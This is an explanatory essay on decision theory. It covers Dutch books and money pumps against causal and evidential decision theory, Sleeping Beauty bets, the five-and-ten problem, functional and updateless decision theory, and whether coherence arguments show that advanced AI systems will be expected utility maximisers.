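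Some changes of mind over time seem harmless. Before Newcomb's predictor examines him, a causal decision theorist would pay to become a one-boxer, but afterward he will still take both boxes because he can no longer influence the prediction. Evidential decision theorists change their minds too. If both boxes were transparent, they would pay beforehand to commit to taking one, but they would take both after seeing the contents. Between Monday and Tuesday, the buyer neither loses influence over the prediction, which the seller has already made, nor learns anything new about it. If he chose a whole plan on Monday, he would avoid the sure loss, but this wouldn't help him if the seller offered the boxes without the Monday step.

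The buyer might still complain that the seller is exploiting what she knows about him, just as a bookie who already knew how a coin had landed could win money from anyone. To answer this complaint, Oesterheld and Conitzer let a third party make the prediction, fill the boxes and give them to the seller. She never looks inside, so she knows no more about their contents than the buyer does.

That doesn't satisfy everyone. *Sleeping Beauty, Dutch Books and Newcomb's Problem*, by the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, discusses another set-up in which causal decision theorists lose money. If one of them, paired with another causal decision theorist, had left her box unopened, she would have faced an expected loss of $15. Schwarz argues that a Dutch book is supposed to reveal an inconsistency in how an agent values things, and that this kind of exploitation doesn't reveal one.

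### Bets on one's own act

The AI alignment researcher Abram Demski draws a more general conclusion in *Dutch-Booking CDT* (2019; CDT is causal decision theory). In his example, which comes from an old story, a man must either stay in Damascus or run to another city. Death has predicted where he will be and is waiting there. The man has no idea which city that is, so on the causal view he has an even chance of surviving in either one.

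While he is choosing, a bookie lets him add a side bet that costs 1 unit of utility and pays 3 if he survives. Its causal value is 0.5 × 3 − 1 = 0.5, so he accepts. Once he has acted, he takes his act as evidence and becomes certain that he will die. The bookie now offers him 0.5 units for agreeing to pay back 3 if he survives, and he accepts that too. The two payments of 3 cancel out, so he loses 0.5 units whether he lives or dies. Foreseeing the second bet doesn't protect him, because the bookie will offer it whether or not he takes the first.

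Demski concludes that an agent's counterfactual expectations should equal its conditional ones. If they differ, a bookie can profit from the difference between how the agent values a bet while choosing and how it values the same bet before or after. Demski intends the argument to cover every way of reasoning about counterfactuals, not just the usual causal one.

The argument constrains an agent's beliefs only about acts that the agent has some chance of performing. The less likely the act, the less the bookie can expect to win, and if the act has probability zero, the bookie can expect to win nothing.

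It also assumes that the bets don't change what the agent does. A comment on the post challenges this assumption with an example. An agent prefers the left path, worth 0, to the right path, worth −10, and would go right only if a cosmic ray disrupted it, which would subtract another 1,000. Its counterfactual value for going right is −10, but its conditional value is −1,010. A bet large enough to tempt the agent to the right would make the two values equal, since going right would no longer be evidence of a cosmic ray.

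Demski replies that the bets can be tiny. Suppose a ray strikes with probability one in a million. Before deciding, the agent pays a millionth of a unit for a contract that pays 2 units if a ray sends the agent right. Going left rules out any payment, so while choosing to go left, the agent sells the contract back for a tenth of what it paid, losing 0.9 millionths of a unit.

But this loss is certain only if the sale still counts when a ray strikes. If the ray also prevents the sale, the agent keeps the contract and collects 2 units. If the sale does count, the agent can avoid the loss by treating its choice as the act and the path it ends up on as an outcome. It will then see that choosing left doesn't rule out a payment, and it will keep the contract. The argument works better for Death in Damascus, where the act itself is the evidence and no accident changes what the man does after he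 chooses.

### A Dutch book for Jeffrey's theory

In *Generalizing Foundations of Decision Theory II*, Demski uses sure losses to argue for the axioms of Jeffrey's theory, on which evidential decision theory rests. The agent starts with a proposition that it will get to make true. A bookie offers to exchange it for others, sometimes for a fee, and then tests which propositions are true. The agent regrets the result if it does no better than it would have by keeping its original proposition. A generalised Dutch book is a strategy for the bookie that makes the agent regret every possible result and leaves it strictly worse off in at least one.

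The argument for Averaging is an example. Suppose the delivery robot likes the canal path at least as much as Market Street, but ranks "the canal path or Market Street" above both. The bookie gives the robot the canal path, then charges it a cent to swap that for the disjunction. The bookie then checks which of the two routes it is. Either way, the robot has paid a cent for a route it likes no more than the canal path, so it would have been better off refusing.

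Demski uses similar schemes to derive Transitivity, the laws of probability and Jeffrey's formula, though the probabilities and utilities may have to include infinitely small quantities. He doesn't need Bolker's Impartiality axiom, because the agent's prices for bets reveal its probabilities directly. However, he gets Completeness by requiring the agent to choose from every set of options. He also assumes the package principle again, that the agent values each contract independently of any others it holds.

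This result doesn't show that evidential decision theory is better than causal decision theory. In Demski's game, the agent obtains a proposition by trading for it, and no predictor has acted on a forecast of the trade. A causal decision theorist could accept Jeffrey's formula as a measure of how welcome news would be and still use a different formula to choose actions.

### Sleeping Beauty's bets

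Evidential decision theorists also face a Dutch book. Conitzer, who co-invented the box offer, had published it six years earlier in *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists* (2015). The paper starts from a puzzle about memory. Beauty goes to sleep on Sunday, and an experimenter tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he wakes her on Monday only. If tails, he wakes her on Monday, erases her memory of that day, and wakes her again on Tuesday. Halfers think her credence in heads when she wakes should be 1/2, and thirders think it should be 1/3.

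In 2004 Christopher Hitchcock found a Dutch book against halfers. On Sunday, Beauty pays $15 for a bet that returns $30 on tails. At each awakening, she pays $10 for a bet that returns $20 on heads. She loses $5 either way. But a halfer who follows evidential decision theory will refuse the awakening bet. If she accepts it now, she will almost certainly accept it at any other awakening, so she expects to lose $20 on tails and gain only $10 on heads. Briggs proved in 2010 that evidential halfers and causal thirders are both safe from Dutch books, assuming Beauty has the same information each time she wakes.

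Conitzer drops this assumption. In his version, Beauty wakes on both days, and two fair coins determine the colour of her room.

| Coins | Probability | Monday's room | Tuesday's room |
|---|---|---|---|
| White, grey | 1/4 | White | Grey |
| White, opposite | 1/4 | White | Black |
| Black, opposite | 1/4 | Black | White |
| Black, grey | 1/4 | Black | Grey |

On Sunday, a bookie sells her a bet for $20 that pays $42 if the second coin lands on grey. Whenever she wakes in a white or black room, he offers her another for $24 that pays $33 if the second coin landed on "opposite". If it landed on grey, she gains $22 on the first bet and loses $24 on the second. If it landed on "opposite", she loses $20 on the first bet and gains $9 twice on the second. If she accepts every bet, she loses $2 either way.

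She accepts the first bet under either theory, since its average payout is $21. Suppose she then wakes in a white room. Three of the table's rows have a white room in them, so halfers and thirders should agree that each has a probability of 1/3. The second coin therefore landed on "opposite" with probability 2/3. On the causal view, the second bet has an average payout of 2/3 × $33 = $22, so she turns it down. On the evidential view, accepting it here is a sign that she also accepts it in the black room. Its value is

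2/3 × $18 − 1/3 × $24 = $4,

so she accepts it. The same reasoning applies if she wakes in a black room.

The calculation assumes that Beauty's decision in one room is evidence of her decision in the other. If she knew that separate parts of her brain made decisions in white and black rooms, she could reject this assumption and turn the bet down. Conitzer replies that we may just as well suppose she knows that colour has no influence on her decisions. The evidence doesn't have to be perfect either, because with these stakes she will accept the bet if doing so raises her credence that she accepts it in the other room by more than one third.

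The evidential calculation is misleading because it leaves out the only case in which accepting the bet in a black room loses money, which is when the coins landed on black and grey. A Beauty in a white room has already excluded that case, so the other bet that she counts as hers always wins. Averaged over all four rows, always accepting the second bet loses $3.

Beauty's bookie doesn't need to know more than she does. He can sleep and forget along with her, and she can know his whole strategy in advance. Conitzer requires that the entire process of offering bets use no information she lacks. The box offer comes close to breaking this rule, since someone fills the boxes according to a prediction that the buyer hasn't seen. But the seller makes the offer whatever the prediction was, so the buyer learns nothing about the prediction from the offer.

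The Dutch book doesn't depend on forgetting either. Conitzer describes two Beauties, one for each colour, who think alike and share a bank account, and together they lose in the same way. He admits that a joint loss is less clearly a sign of irrationality. An evidential decision theorist could also avoid this Dutch book by treating her choice as evidence about things like a lesion or a predictor's forecast, but not about similar decisions.

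Other versions of the puzzle count against causal decision theory. *A Dutch book for CDT thirders* (2020) presents a Dutch book against causal thirders in a more general version of the puzzle. Together with Hitchcock's Dutch book against causal halfers, it leaves causal decision theorists open to a Dutch book whichever answer they give. Zhang (2026) also claims in *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* that causal decision theory exposes thirders to a Dutch book, but uses this to defend the halfers.

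### Which plans are available?

An agent isn't irrational merely because another agent would have ended up richer. A bookie could pick any theory and pay only the people who follow it, so every theory would fail that test. For this reason, Oesterheld and Conitzer, as well as Demski, compare the agent's result with something it could have had by turning the bookie down, so their arguments depend on which results were available to it.

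*Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)* discusses how the philosopher Arif Ahmed uses this point against causal decision theory. The simplest argument for taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem is that we shouldn't choose an act we know would leave us worse off than some alternative we can identify. Ahmed argues that any reason to accept this principle for single acts is also a reason to accept it for sequences of acts. The buyer who pays on Monday violates the principle for sequences, because he knows that refusing twice would leave him 20 cents better off.

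He can answer, as Buchak did for Rhoda, that refusing twice was not an option, because on Monday he could decide only whether to pay. Beauty can give the same answer. On Sunday she expects to lose $3 on average from her later bets, so she would pay the bookie $2 to stay away, although she could refuse his bets for free each time she woke. In both cases, an earlier self pays to restrain a later self that follows the same theory.

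So a sure loss doesn't favour either theory until we decide whether a plan can be available to an agent that won't carry it out. If such a plan is available, both theories need revising, at least as rules for choosing one act at a time. Otherwise, neither loss shows that the agent passed over a better option. The single box offer avoids this question because it involves only one choice, but its buyer loses only on average, and a causal decision theorist rejects that average as a guide to what he should do.

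Oesterheld and Conitzer think it would be odd to accept Dutch book arguments for expected utility and then ignore them here. Whether the cases are alike depends on what the original arguments showed. On Ramsey's reading, the robot that valued two tickets at $1.02 went wrong by giving the same thing two values. The buyer seems to do this too. On Monday he values Tuesday's purchase at −25 cents, and on Tuesday he values it at 50 cents or more, though he has learned nothing in between. He will say that the first value is a forecast of how he will fare, while the second is the difference his act would make. Evidential decision theorists deny that a choice should depend on any such difference, and the two sides already disagreed about this in Newcomb's problem.

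## How can an agent reason about actions its own program rules out?

Causal and evidential decision theory both compare the act an agent will perform with acts it won't. If the agent is a deterministic program, only one of these acts is possible. Suppose the delivery robot's program returns "canal path" on this morning's inputs. This is a mathematical fact about the program, so asking what would happen if it returned "Market Street" on the same inputs means supposing something as impossible as a different answer to a sum.

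This problem arises only if the robot can foresee its own output. If it can read its own code and work out that it will take the canal path, the usual tools for evaluating other routes stop working. In classical logic, "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false, so it is true that if the robot takes Market Street it will arrive in 15 minutes, and also true that if it takes Market Street it won't. The evidential formula requires P(o | A), which is P(o and A) / P(A), or 0/0 once the robot is certain that it won't do A. Pearl's do-operator still gives an answer because it replaces only the equation for the act, but the robot then imagines its body taking Market Street while its program, and any copy of the program elsewhere, still returns "canal path".

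### The five-and-ten problem

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) shows how badly this can go wrong when an agent chooses between a $5 bill and a $10 bill. The agent is a program, A, and its environment is another program, U. A's goal is to make U return as large a number as possible, and A knows the code of both programs.

- U returns 10 if A returns 10, and 5 if A returns 5.
- A searches for proofs of statements of the form "if A returns 5, U returns x, and if A returns 10, U returns y". If it finds one in which x is greater than y, it returns 5. Otherwise it returns 10.

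If the search is long enough, A takes the $5, even though we would expect the search to fail and A to take the $10. Let S be the statement "if A returns 5, U returns 5, and if A returns 10, U returns 0".

1. Suppose that S has a proof within reach of A's search.
2. A then finds this proof, or another in which x is greater than y, and returns 5.
3. U therefore returns 5, so the first half of S is true.
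4. A doesn't return 10, so the second half of S has a false antecedent and is also true.
5. So if S is provable, S is true.

A's proof system can carry out this reasoning too, so it can prove "if S is provable, then S is true". Löb proved in 1955 that a system that can prove this about a statement can also prove the statement itself. A system can therefore prove it only about statements it can prove anyway, even though we trust all its proofs. So S has a proof by Löb's theorem, and given enough time A finds it and takes the $5.

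The proof contains no mistake. S is true, but only because A takes the $5. A goes wrong by treating "if A returns 10, U returns 0" as information about what it would get by taking the $10. Demski and Garrabrant call such a proof spurious. Thinking for longer doesn't help A, and since it never takes the $10, it never sees any evidence against its conclusion.

### Attempts at a repair

A could instead look for any proof of what both acts lead to, starting with the shortest, and take the act with the better proven outcome. It would then take the $10, because there is a very short proof based directly on U's code. But if we replace U with a long, roundabout program that gives the same results, that proof gets longer. Spurious proofs don't get much longer, so A may find one of them first.

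*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) describes a method that starts from the best outcome. A first looks for a proof that some act leads to $10, and performs that act if it finds one. If there is no such proof, it does the same for $5. This works because A now relies on a statement about the act it actually performs. If A took the $5 because of a proof that "if A returns 5, U returns 10", that statement would be false, and a sound proof system can't prove false statements. "If A returns 10, U returns 10" is easy to prove, so A takes the $10.

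The method has serious limitations. No program can decide in general whether a proof exists, so Soares and Fallenstein offer the method as a definition of the best choice, not as something to run. It needs provable outcomes, which are rare where chance is involved. It can also give wrong results when applied to other programs. Suppose High pays $3, Medium $2 and Low $1, and a program always returns Low. We can prove that the program doesn't return Medium, so we can also prove that if it returned Medium, it would get $3. The method may therefore select Medium as the program's best option.

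Even a correct proof can leave the agent worse off. In a game that Soares and Fallenstein discuss, two players each write down a number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives their own number in dollars. Otherwise both get nothing. A human who has heard that the agent is a superb predictor writes 9. The agent proves that the human will write 9, so it writes 1.

Another idea is to make the agent slightly unsure of its own act, since hardware can fail. This avoids dividing by zero, but the agent would then judge an act by what usually accompanies a malfunction, as in the cosmic-ray example. Alternatively, the agent could try every act now and then, at moments it can't predict, and would soon learn what a $10 bill is worth. Researchers call this epsilon-exploration.

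However, a random act can have different results from the same act done deliberately. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent applying to be a security guard, with an employer who can read its source code. The employer may overlook a random theft, or fail to foresee it, but would never hire an agent whose program chooses to steal. The guard could wrongly conclude from its random thefts that it would benefit from choosing to steal.

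### Functional decision theory

The employer's decision depends on what the guard's program would do. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) build a general theory on this kind of dependence. They treat a decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and ask which output would have the best results. If two calculators compute 6,288 + 1,048, both will show 7,336, although neither affects the other. They say that both displays "subjunctively depend" on the same function. When a functional decision theorist supposes that her decision function had a different output, she also supposes that everything that depends on that output changes, including the choices of her exact copies and the forecasts that good predictors make about her.

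"Functional Decision Theory: A New Theory of Instrumental Rationality" illustrates its theory with two psychological twins, who reason the same way and must each cooperate or defect in separate rooms. If both cooperate, each gets $1,000,000. If both defect, each gets $1,000. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. Causal decision theory recommends defecting, because it earns an extra $1,000 whatever the other twin does. Functional decision theory recommends cooperating, because the same decision function determines both choices, so they can't differ. Evidential decision theory also recommends cooperating, but its simplest version advises against smoking in the smoking lesion problem, where a lesion causes both a love of smoking and cancer, but smoking doesn't cause cancer. Functional decision theory recommends smoking, because the lesion doesn't depend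 on the output of anyone's decision function.

If x is what the agent has observed and F(x) is the output of its decision function on that input, the two rules are:

- Causal: choose the a that maximises E[U | do(Act = a), x]
- Functional: choose the a that maximises E[U | do(F(x) = a)]

The functional rule changes the function's output instead of the physical act. It also doesn't condition on x, which only specifies the input.

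To use this rule, we need a graph showing what else would be different if F(x) were different. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that nobody knows how to build such a graph in general, and call this perhaps the largest open problem for their theory. We can test a causal graph by sending the robot down Market Street and seeing whether the stalls move, but we can't test this graph the same way because we can't make a function return something other than what it returns. Soares and Fallenstein ask how an agent would recognise its own algorithm in another programming language or in deliberately obscured code. They also ask how it should treat an opponent whose rough model of the agent only tends to match the agent's output.

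Yudkowsky and Soares consider the difficulty "technical rather than philosophical". They point out that mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, even though either the conjecture or its negation is probably a contradiction. But those mathematicians don't know which of the two is impossible, whereas an agent that has worked out its own choice knows which actions its program rules out. Logical induction assigns credences to unproved claims, but *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) leaves open whether these credences are useful for reasoning about logically impossible suppositions.

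### What the critics say

In his 2019 post *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher William MacAskill observes that many people in the online rationality community take functional decision theory very seriously, while academic decision theorists do not. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz describes refereeing a paper defending the theory for a philosophy journal. He recommended major revisions, but the editors rejected it. He also thinks the theory is wrong. Levinstein and Soares (2020) published a separate case for the theory, *Cheating Death in Damascus*, in *The Journal of Philosophy*. Their paper includes new counterexamples to causal and evidential decision theory.

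MacAskill objects that functional decision theory violates a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, which is that if you know exactly what each act will bring, you should choose the one that brings the most. Suppose both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent, and the predictor puts $1,000,000 in the large one only if it expects you to leave the $1,000 behind on seeing both boxes full. If you see two full boxes, then under functional decision theory you should leave the $1,000, although you could take it as well.

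Yudkowsky and Soares reply that agents who would take the $1,000 hardly ever see two full boxes. They compare the problem with a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a driver finds a traveller dying in the desert and offers a lift to the city for $1,000, payable on arrival. The driver can detect lies with 99 per cent accuracy. A causal or evidential decision theorist would see no reason to pay once in the city, so neither can honestly promise to pay, and the driver leaves them behind. Many people think the traveller should pay, and Yudkowsky and Soares argue that leaving the $1,000 in the box is the same choice.

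A causal decision theorist can accept that it is better to be the kind of agent who pays, and explain this through the agent's preferences. A traveller who values keeping promises gets the lift and then pays because she wants to. We might therefore build a robot that cares about keeping its promises without adopting a new theory of rational choice. This explanation works better for the desert case than for the box case, where the agent has promised nothing.

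MacAskill also considers the theory deeply indeterminate. Its advice depends on which other systems compute the agent's function. When a system does so only roughly, there may be no fact about whether it computes that function or a slightly different one. In that case, further research wouldn't supply the missing graph.

Comparing agents' winnings won't settle the dispute without an agreed measure of success. Sjölander complains that Levinstein and Soares declare which theories get Newcomb's problem and Death in Damascus right without defining such a measure. Neal, also writing in 2026, extends his defence of causal decision theory to the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, in which he thinks players should defect. He also points out that you might be the predictor's simulation, in which case your choice would cause the prediction in the ordinary way. That possibility might replace logical counterfactuals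 in some problems, but not in the five-and-ten problem, which has no predictor.

### Counterfactual mugging

Vladimir Nesov posed a harder problem in 2009. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, the predictor asks you for $100. If it lands heads, the predictor gives you $10,000, but only if it predicts that you would have paid had the coin landed tails. You know all this, and the coin has landed tails. Should you pay?

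| Policy | Heads | Tails | Expected value before the toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay if asked | $10,000 | −$100 | $4,950 |
| Refuse if asked | $0 | $0 | $0 |

These figures are for a perfect predictor, but paying is the better policy whenever the predictor is right more than 50.5 per cent of the time. After the toss, however, only the tails column seems to matter, and paying costs you $100 with nothing in return. Causal decision theory therefore recommends refusing. So does evidential decision theory, because you already know that the coin landed tails, so paying is no evidence that you'll get the $10,000. Yet before the toss, followers of either theory would give up almost $4,950 to bind themselves to pay.

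Demski and Garrabrant describe an equivalent card game with an ordinary opponent. Alice draws a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability p that the card is high, and Alice loses p² dollars. Bob does best by being honest, and he understands how Alice thinks. Showing a low card reduces her loss to zero. But if she always shows low cards, Bob knows that a hidden card is high, so she loses $1 on every high card and 50 cents on average. If she never shows her card, Bob always says 1/2 and she loses 25 cents every time. So before the draw, her best plan is never to show her card, but once she sees a low card, showing it would save her 25 cents.

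Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, recommends keeping to the plan. The agent compares policies, each of which assigns an act to every possible observation, and picks the one with the highest expected utility by its original credences. It then takes the act that policy assigns to what it has observed. So it pays the $100, and in Alice's position it hides the low card. The functional rule also recommends paying, because it doesn't condition on tails and so still counts the $10,000.

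Choosing policies and changing the output of a function are separate ideas, and *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) shows this by combining them in different ways. An updateless causal decision theorist takes one box in Newcomb's problem but still defects in the prisoner's dilemma, because her policy has no causal influence on the other player.

Soares and Fallenstein show why this matters with a blackmail case. A researcher can release a computer virus that will cost an agent $150 million unless it pays $100 million, and will release it only if confident that the agent will pay. An agent that chooses a policy in advance will refuse, so the researcher doesn't release the virus. But if the researcher makes the forecast from an old copy of the agent's code, then on the causal view the agent's present policy can't influence what that copy does, so the agent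 pays. To refuse, it has to treat the copy's output and its own as a single output.

Updateless decision theory needs an earlier self that could foresee every possible situation. Demski and Garrabrant note that real agents think of new possibilities as they go, so their original credences may not cover the situation they are in. It is also unclear how much an agent should pretend not to know. If the predictor used a distant digit of π instead of a coin, the agent would have to choose as if it didn't know the digit, even after calculating it.

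### Updating beliefs and choosing acts

Lewis's Dutch book supports conditionalisation as a rule for revising credences. Counterfactual mugging raises the further question of whether an agent should always choose the act that looks best by its revised credences. The two rules go together when the result of observing x depends only on what the agent does after observing x. The expected utility of a policy π is then

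EU(π) = Σ P(x) × EU(π(x) | x).

Each observation contributes its own term, so we can find the best policy by choosing the best act for each x separately, using credences updated on x. But in counterfactual mugging, the payoff after heads depends on the act the policy assigns to tails, so we can't maximise the terms one at a time.

Lewis's bookie offered bets on festivals and stalls, which paid the same whatever the robot would have done in other circumstances. His argument therefore doesn't count against updateless agents. Such an agent can be certain that the coin landed tails, and will accept a simple side bet on tails, but it still considers the $10,000 relevant to whether it should pay. To show that the agent is wrong, we would need something like Decision-Tree Separability, the principle that resolute choosers reject.

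Yudkowsky and Soares appeal to the value of information to argue against updating before acting. They say a rational agent should never expect to be worse off for learning something, yet an evidential decision theorist would pay for a blindfold to avoid seeing whether the transparent box was full. Schwarz rejects this premise, calling the conclusion of I. J. Good's 1967 proof that information never lowers expected utility "clearly false". He also claims that even a plan that maximises expected utility, and that you are sure you will follow, can tell you to do things you shouldn't. If he is right, you can't show that you should pay after tails just by showing that paying was the best plan before the toss.

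### Learning without counterfactuals

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, avoid asking what the agent would have received from another act. Their agent faces a long series of decisions. In each round it chooses an option, estimates its reward on a scale from 0 to 1, and then sees only the reward it gets. It also considers a set of hypotheses, which are programs that recommend an option and promise a reward in each round. The agent is rational in their sense if it meets two conditions:

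- In the long run, its estimates are not higher on average than its rewards.
- If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate infinitely often, the agent must keep testing it by following its recommendations, and the total shortfall of the rewards below the promises must grow without limit.

An agent that knew every logical truth would contradict itself when faced with some offers. In one such offer, option 1 pays 0.5, and option 2 pays 1 if the agent's program chooses option 1 and nothing otherwise. If the agent knew that it would choose option 1, it would prefer option 2, and vice versa. One hypothesis always recommends option 1 and predicts a reward of 0.5. The prediction is correct in every test, so the agent can estimate less than 0.5 only finitely often. The agent's average reward must therefore be at least 0.5 in the long run. Option 2 pays nothing whenever the agent chooses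 it, so the agent learns to choose option 1 in all but a vanishing share of rounds. It can learn this without working out what option 2 would have paid.

The same reasoning deals with a repeated five-and-ten problem. Let $10 count as a reward of 1, and consider the hypothesis that recommends the $10 bill and promises a reward of 1. An agent that kept taking the $5 would have to reject this hypothesis repeatedly, but no test would justify doing so, because taking the $10 always yields the promised reward.

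Oesterheld and colleagues show that a program can meet their conditions by holding an auction among hypotheses. The highest bidder chooses the option, pays the reward it promised and receives the actual reward. A hypothesis can't bid more than it owns, so those that promise too much run out of money, but small allowances let them bid again later. The agent needs only slightly more computing time than the hypotheses it considers.

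These agents learn to take one box in Newcomb's problem. Two of them can learn to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, though the theorem also allows many other results. All the guarantees hold only in the long run, so the theory can't guide someone who faces a single strange offer. It is also based only on the reward in the current round. If each request for $100 in counterfactual mugging is a separate round, the agent should learn to refuse, because refusing always brings the higher reward in that round. Oesterheld and colleagues leave open whether a stronger version of their conditions would also make an agent's beliefs coherent as logical induction does, and whether the theory can help anyone build better systems.

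## Will advanced AI systems be expected utility maximisers?

Philosophers use money pumps and Dutch books to argue about how an agent ought to choose. Some AI researchers use them to predict how advanced AI systems will choose. Omohundro (2007), in *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence*, argues that self-improvement makes systems converge on an architecture that comes from von Neumann's work in economics. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky developed the idea in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017). We can set out the argument in three steps:

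1. An agent that violates the axioms of expected utility theory will in some situations follow a dominated strategy, which is a plan that is worse by its own lights than another available plan.
2. Capable agents won't follow dominated strategies, because they, their designers or their training will have removed them.
3. So capable agents will act as expected utility maximisers.

The conclusion is only about behaviour, so it doesn't require a system to store a utility function. Predicting danger also requires the premise that we can learn something useful about what a system will do from knowing that it maximises expected utility. In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, Bales (2023) examines a version of the argument that includes this premise. He rejects all the premises as they stand but thinks weaker ones may be defensible.

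### Waste without a bookie

Yudkowsky's essay begins with a money pump for pizza slices, but the next two examples don't involve anyone trying to exploit the agent. In one, a hospital administrator wants only to save as many lives as possible. A liver transplant would cost $1,000,000 and save one life, while a dialysis machine would cost $100,000 and save three. If he buys the transplant but not the machine, he saves two fewer lives and spends $900,000 more than if he had done the reverse. To avoid such waste, he must act as if he put a consistent price on a life, even if he would never think of doing so. Yudkowsky allows for exceptions when an option costs more than the remaining budget.

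In another example, Alice has 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades the 8 apples for 2 oranges, then one orange for 2 apples, and another orange for 3 apples. She ends up with 5 apples and 1 orange, so she has lost 3 apples and gained nothing. No consistent exchange rate fits her trades, because she gave 4 apples for each orange and then accepted only 2 or 3 apples for each orange she traded away.

Yudkowsky grants that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation to achieve. But he thinks a powerful AI's remaining mistakes may be too subtle for people to find, in which case it would still look coherent to us. Arbital's *Coherence theorems* makes the same qualified prediction about an AI whose development has removed all the self-defeating behaviour that humans can see.

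### What the cited theorems say

In 2023 Thornley argued that no theorem states the first premise. He went through the results that AI researchers had cited for it and found a gap in each.

| Theorem | What it identifies | What the first premise still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern, Savage, Bolker–Jeffrey | Preferences that fit expected utility | A link between breaking an axiom and losing something |
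| Dutch book theorems | Credences that avoid a sure loss | A constraint on preferences |
| Cox's theorem | Degrees of belief that behave like probabilities | A constraint on preferences and a link to losses |
| Complete class theorem | Policies that no other policy dominates | A reason why preferences must be complete and transitive |

The statistician Abraham Wald's complete class theorem comes closest. Under suitable conditions, a policy for choosing an action after each possible observation is undominated if and only if it maximises expected utility for some assignment of probabilities to the ways the world could be.

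One of these conditions, that the agent can choose between its options at random, is easy to miss. Suppose someone will toss a coin, and an agent may pay $1 for a bet on heads or on tails that returns $3 if it wins. Neither bet dominates passing, because either could lose $1. But passing is never the best choice, whatever the agent's credence in heads, because at least one bet has an expected gain of 50 cents or more. The theorem therefore fails here unless the agent can randomise. If it picks a bet by tossing its own coin, its expected gain is 50 cents whichever way the first coin lands, so this policy dominates passing.

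The theorem derives the agent's probabilities but assumes its utilities are given. It therefore doesn't apply to Maya, who has no single utility function because she can't rank law against the orchestra.

Yudkowsky replied that a trader can exploit an agent with gaps in its preferences by using the gaps to complete a cycle, since the agent has no preference against the swaps. This would establish Completeness, and the complete class theorem could supply the rest of the argument. But Thornley's rule, never to choose anything worse than an option already turned down, protects Maya from such a trader. Yudkowsky also challenged Thornley to name something that powerfully steers the future, follows no dominated strategy and can't be viewed as maximising expected utility. The challenge would be fair if Thornley claimed that such systems will exist, but he claims only that the theorems don't rule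 them out.

Another reply is that Thornley defines "coherence theorem" too narrowly. He reserves the term for theorems stating that an agent is liable to follow dominated strategies unless it can be represented as an expected utility maximiser. Yudkowsky uses it more loosely for any result that links avoiding some kind of self-defeating behaviour to some kind of consistency. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, gave a small example in which an agent has a price for switching between any two possible worlds, and no series of switches can return it to its starting world at a net cost. If the agent would pay to move from world 1 to world 2, and from 2 to 3, it must be paid to move from 3 back to 1.

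Thornley accepts this result but points out that it only rules out cycles. It also assumes Completeness by giving the agent a price for every switch. Shah considers it harmless to omit such assumptions from an informal summary, as people often do when they describe theorems in English. But the omission matters here because Completeness is part of what the argument is supposed to establish. Many theorems count as coherence theorems on Yudkowsky's definition, but none of those in the table proves the first premise.

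Wentworth, who defends coherence arguments, agrees that the classic theorems assume properties that a powerful agent might lack, so they don't show that a powerful agent must be an expected utility maximiser. He thinks a theorem showing this would first need a mathematical definition of a powerful agent, and suggests starting from the idea of pushing the world into a relatively small set of states.

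Bales also objects to the first premise because nobody has found a true money pump for Continuity. For example, an AI that assigned infinite disvalue to the suffering of infinitely many people could violate the axiom without ever paying for nothing. He suggests dropping Continuity from the prediction or keeping it as a simplifying assumption.

### A theorem about final states

In August 2024 Wentworth and Lorell published *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*, which involves no trades, prices or adversaries. At each time step t, up to a final time T, the world is in a state S[t] and the agent takes an action A[t], which together determine the next state, S[t+1]. A policy specifies an action for every state at every time. Only the final state has value. The theorem identifies the policies that aren't optimal under any assignment of values to the final states, except the trivial one that values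 them all equally and so makes every policy optimal.

Suppose the delivery robot can move in one step between any two of the depot, the market and the harbour, and its policy is to stay wherever it is. If this policy is optimal, the depot must be at least as good a place to end up as the other two, because the robot could have left the depot for either. The same reasoning applies to the market and the harbour. The policy can therefore be optimal only if all three are equally good places to end up.

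The general proof uses the same idea:

1. Working backwards from time T, give each earlier state the value of the best final state that the agent can still reach from it.
2. An optimal policy always moves to a next state with the highest value available. If it chooses X over Y from one state, and Y over X from another state at the same time, X and Y must have equal values.
3. Follow the policy from X and from Y until time T. The two final states must also have equal values.
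4. If these equalities connect all the final states, directly or through others, then all final states have the same value.

If the equalities leave more than one group of final states, we can rank the groups by the policy's choices between them, which gives a set of unequal values for which the policy is optimal. The argument also extends to nearly optimal policies. If a policy always gets within ε of the best achievable value, two final states that it treats inconsistently can differ in value by at most ε.

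The theorem doesn't rebut Thornley's argument, because its preferences are inferred from choices, which can't distinguish a preferential gap from indifference. Suppose Maya chooses the orchestra over law in one state, and law less $20 over the orchestra in another. Any values that fit both choices must make law less $20 at least as good as law, although she prefers law. Yet she never takes an option that is worse than another available at the time. As in the pizza example, we can find a loss if a fair coin decides which state she faces and we compare policies before the toss. Choosing law in the first state and the orchestra in the second would give her the same chance of the orchestra, and an even chance of law instead of law less $20.

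Wentworth and Lorell call the theorem a toy mainly because it leaves out uncertainty. If the robot couldn't tell which state it was in, the proof would fail, and the robot might have reason to store information in the world, perhaps by leaving itself notes.

The theorem also rules out no behaviour if each state records the whole route that led to it. Suppose the state includes a complete log of the robot's movements. Two routes to the harbour then end in different states, so the robot never chooses between the same two states from different starting points. Its choices therefore can't conflict, and any behaviour is optimal for some values.

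### The twitching robot

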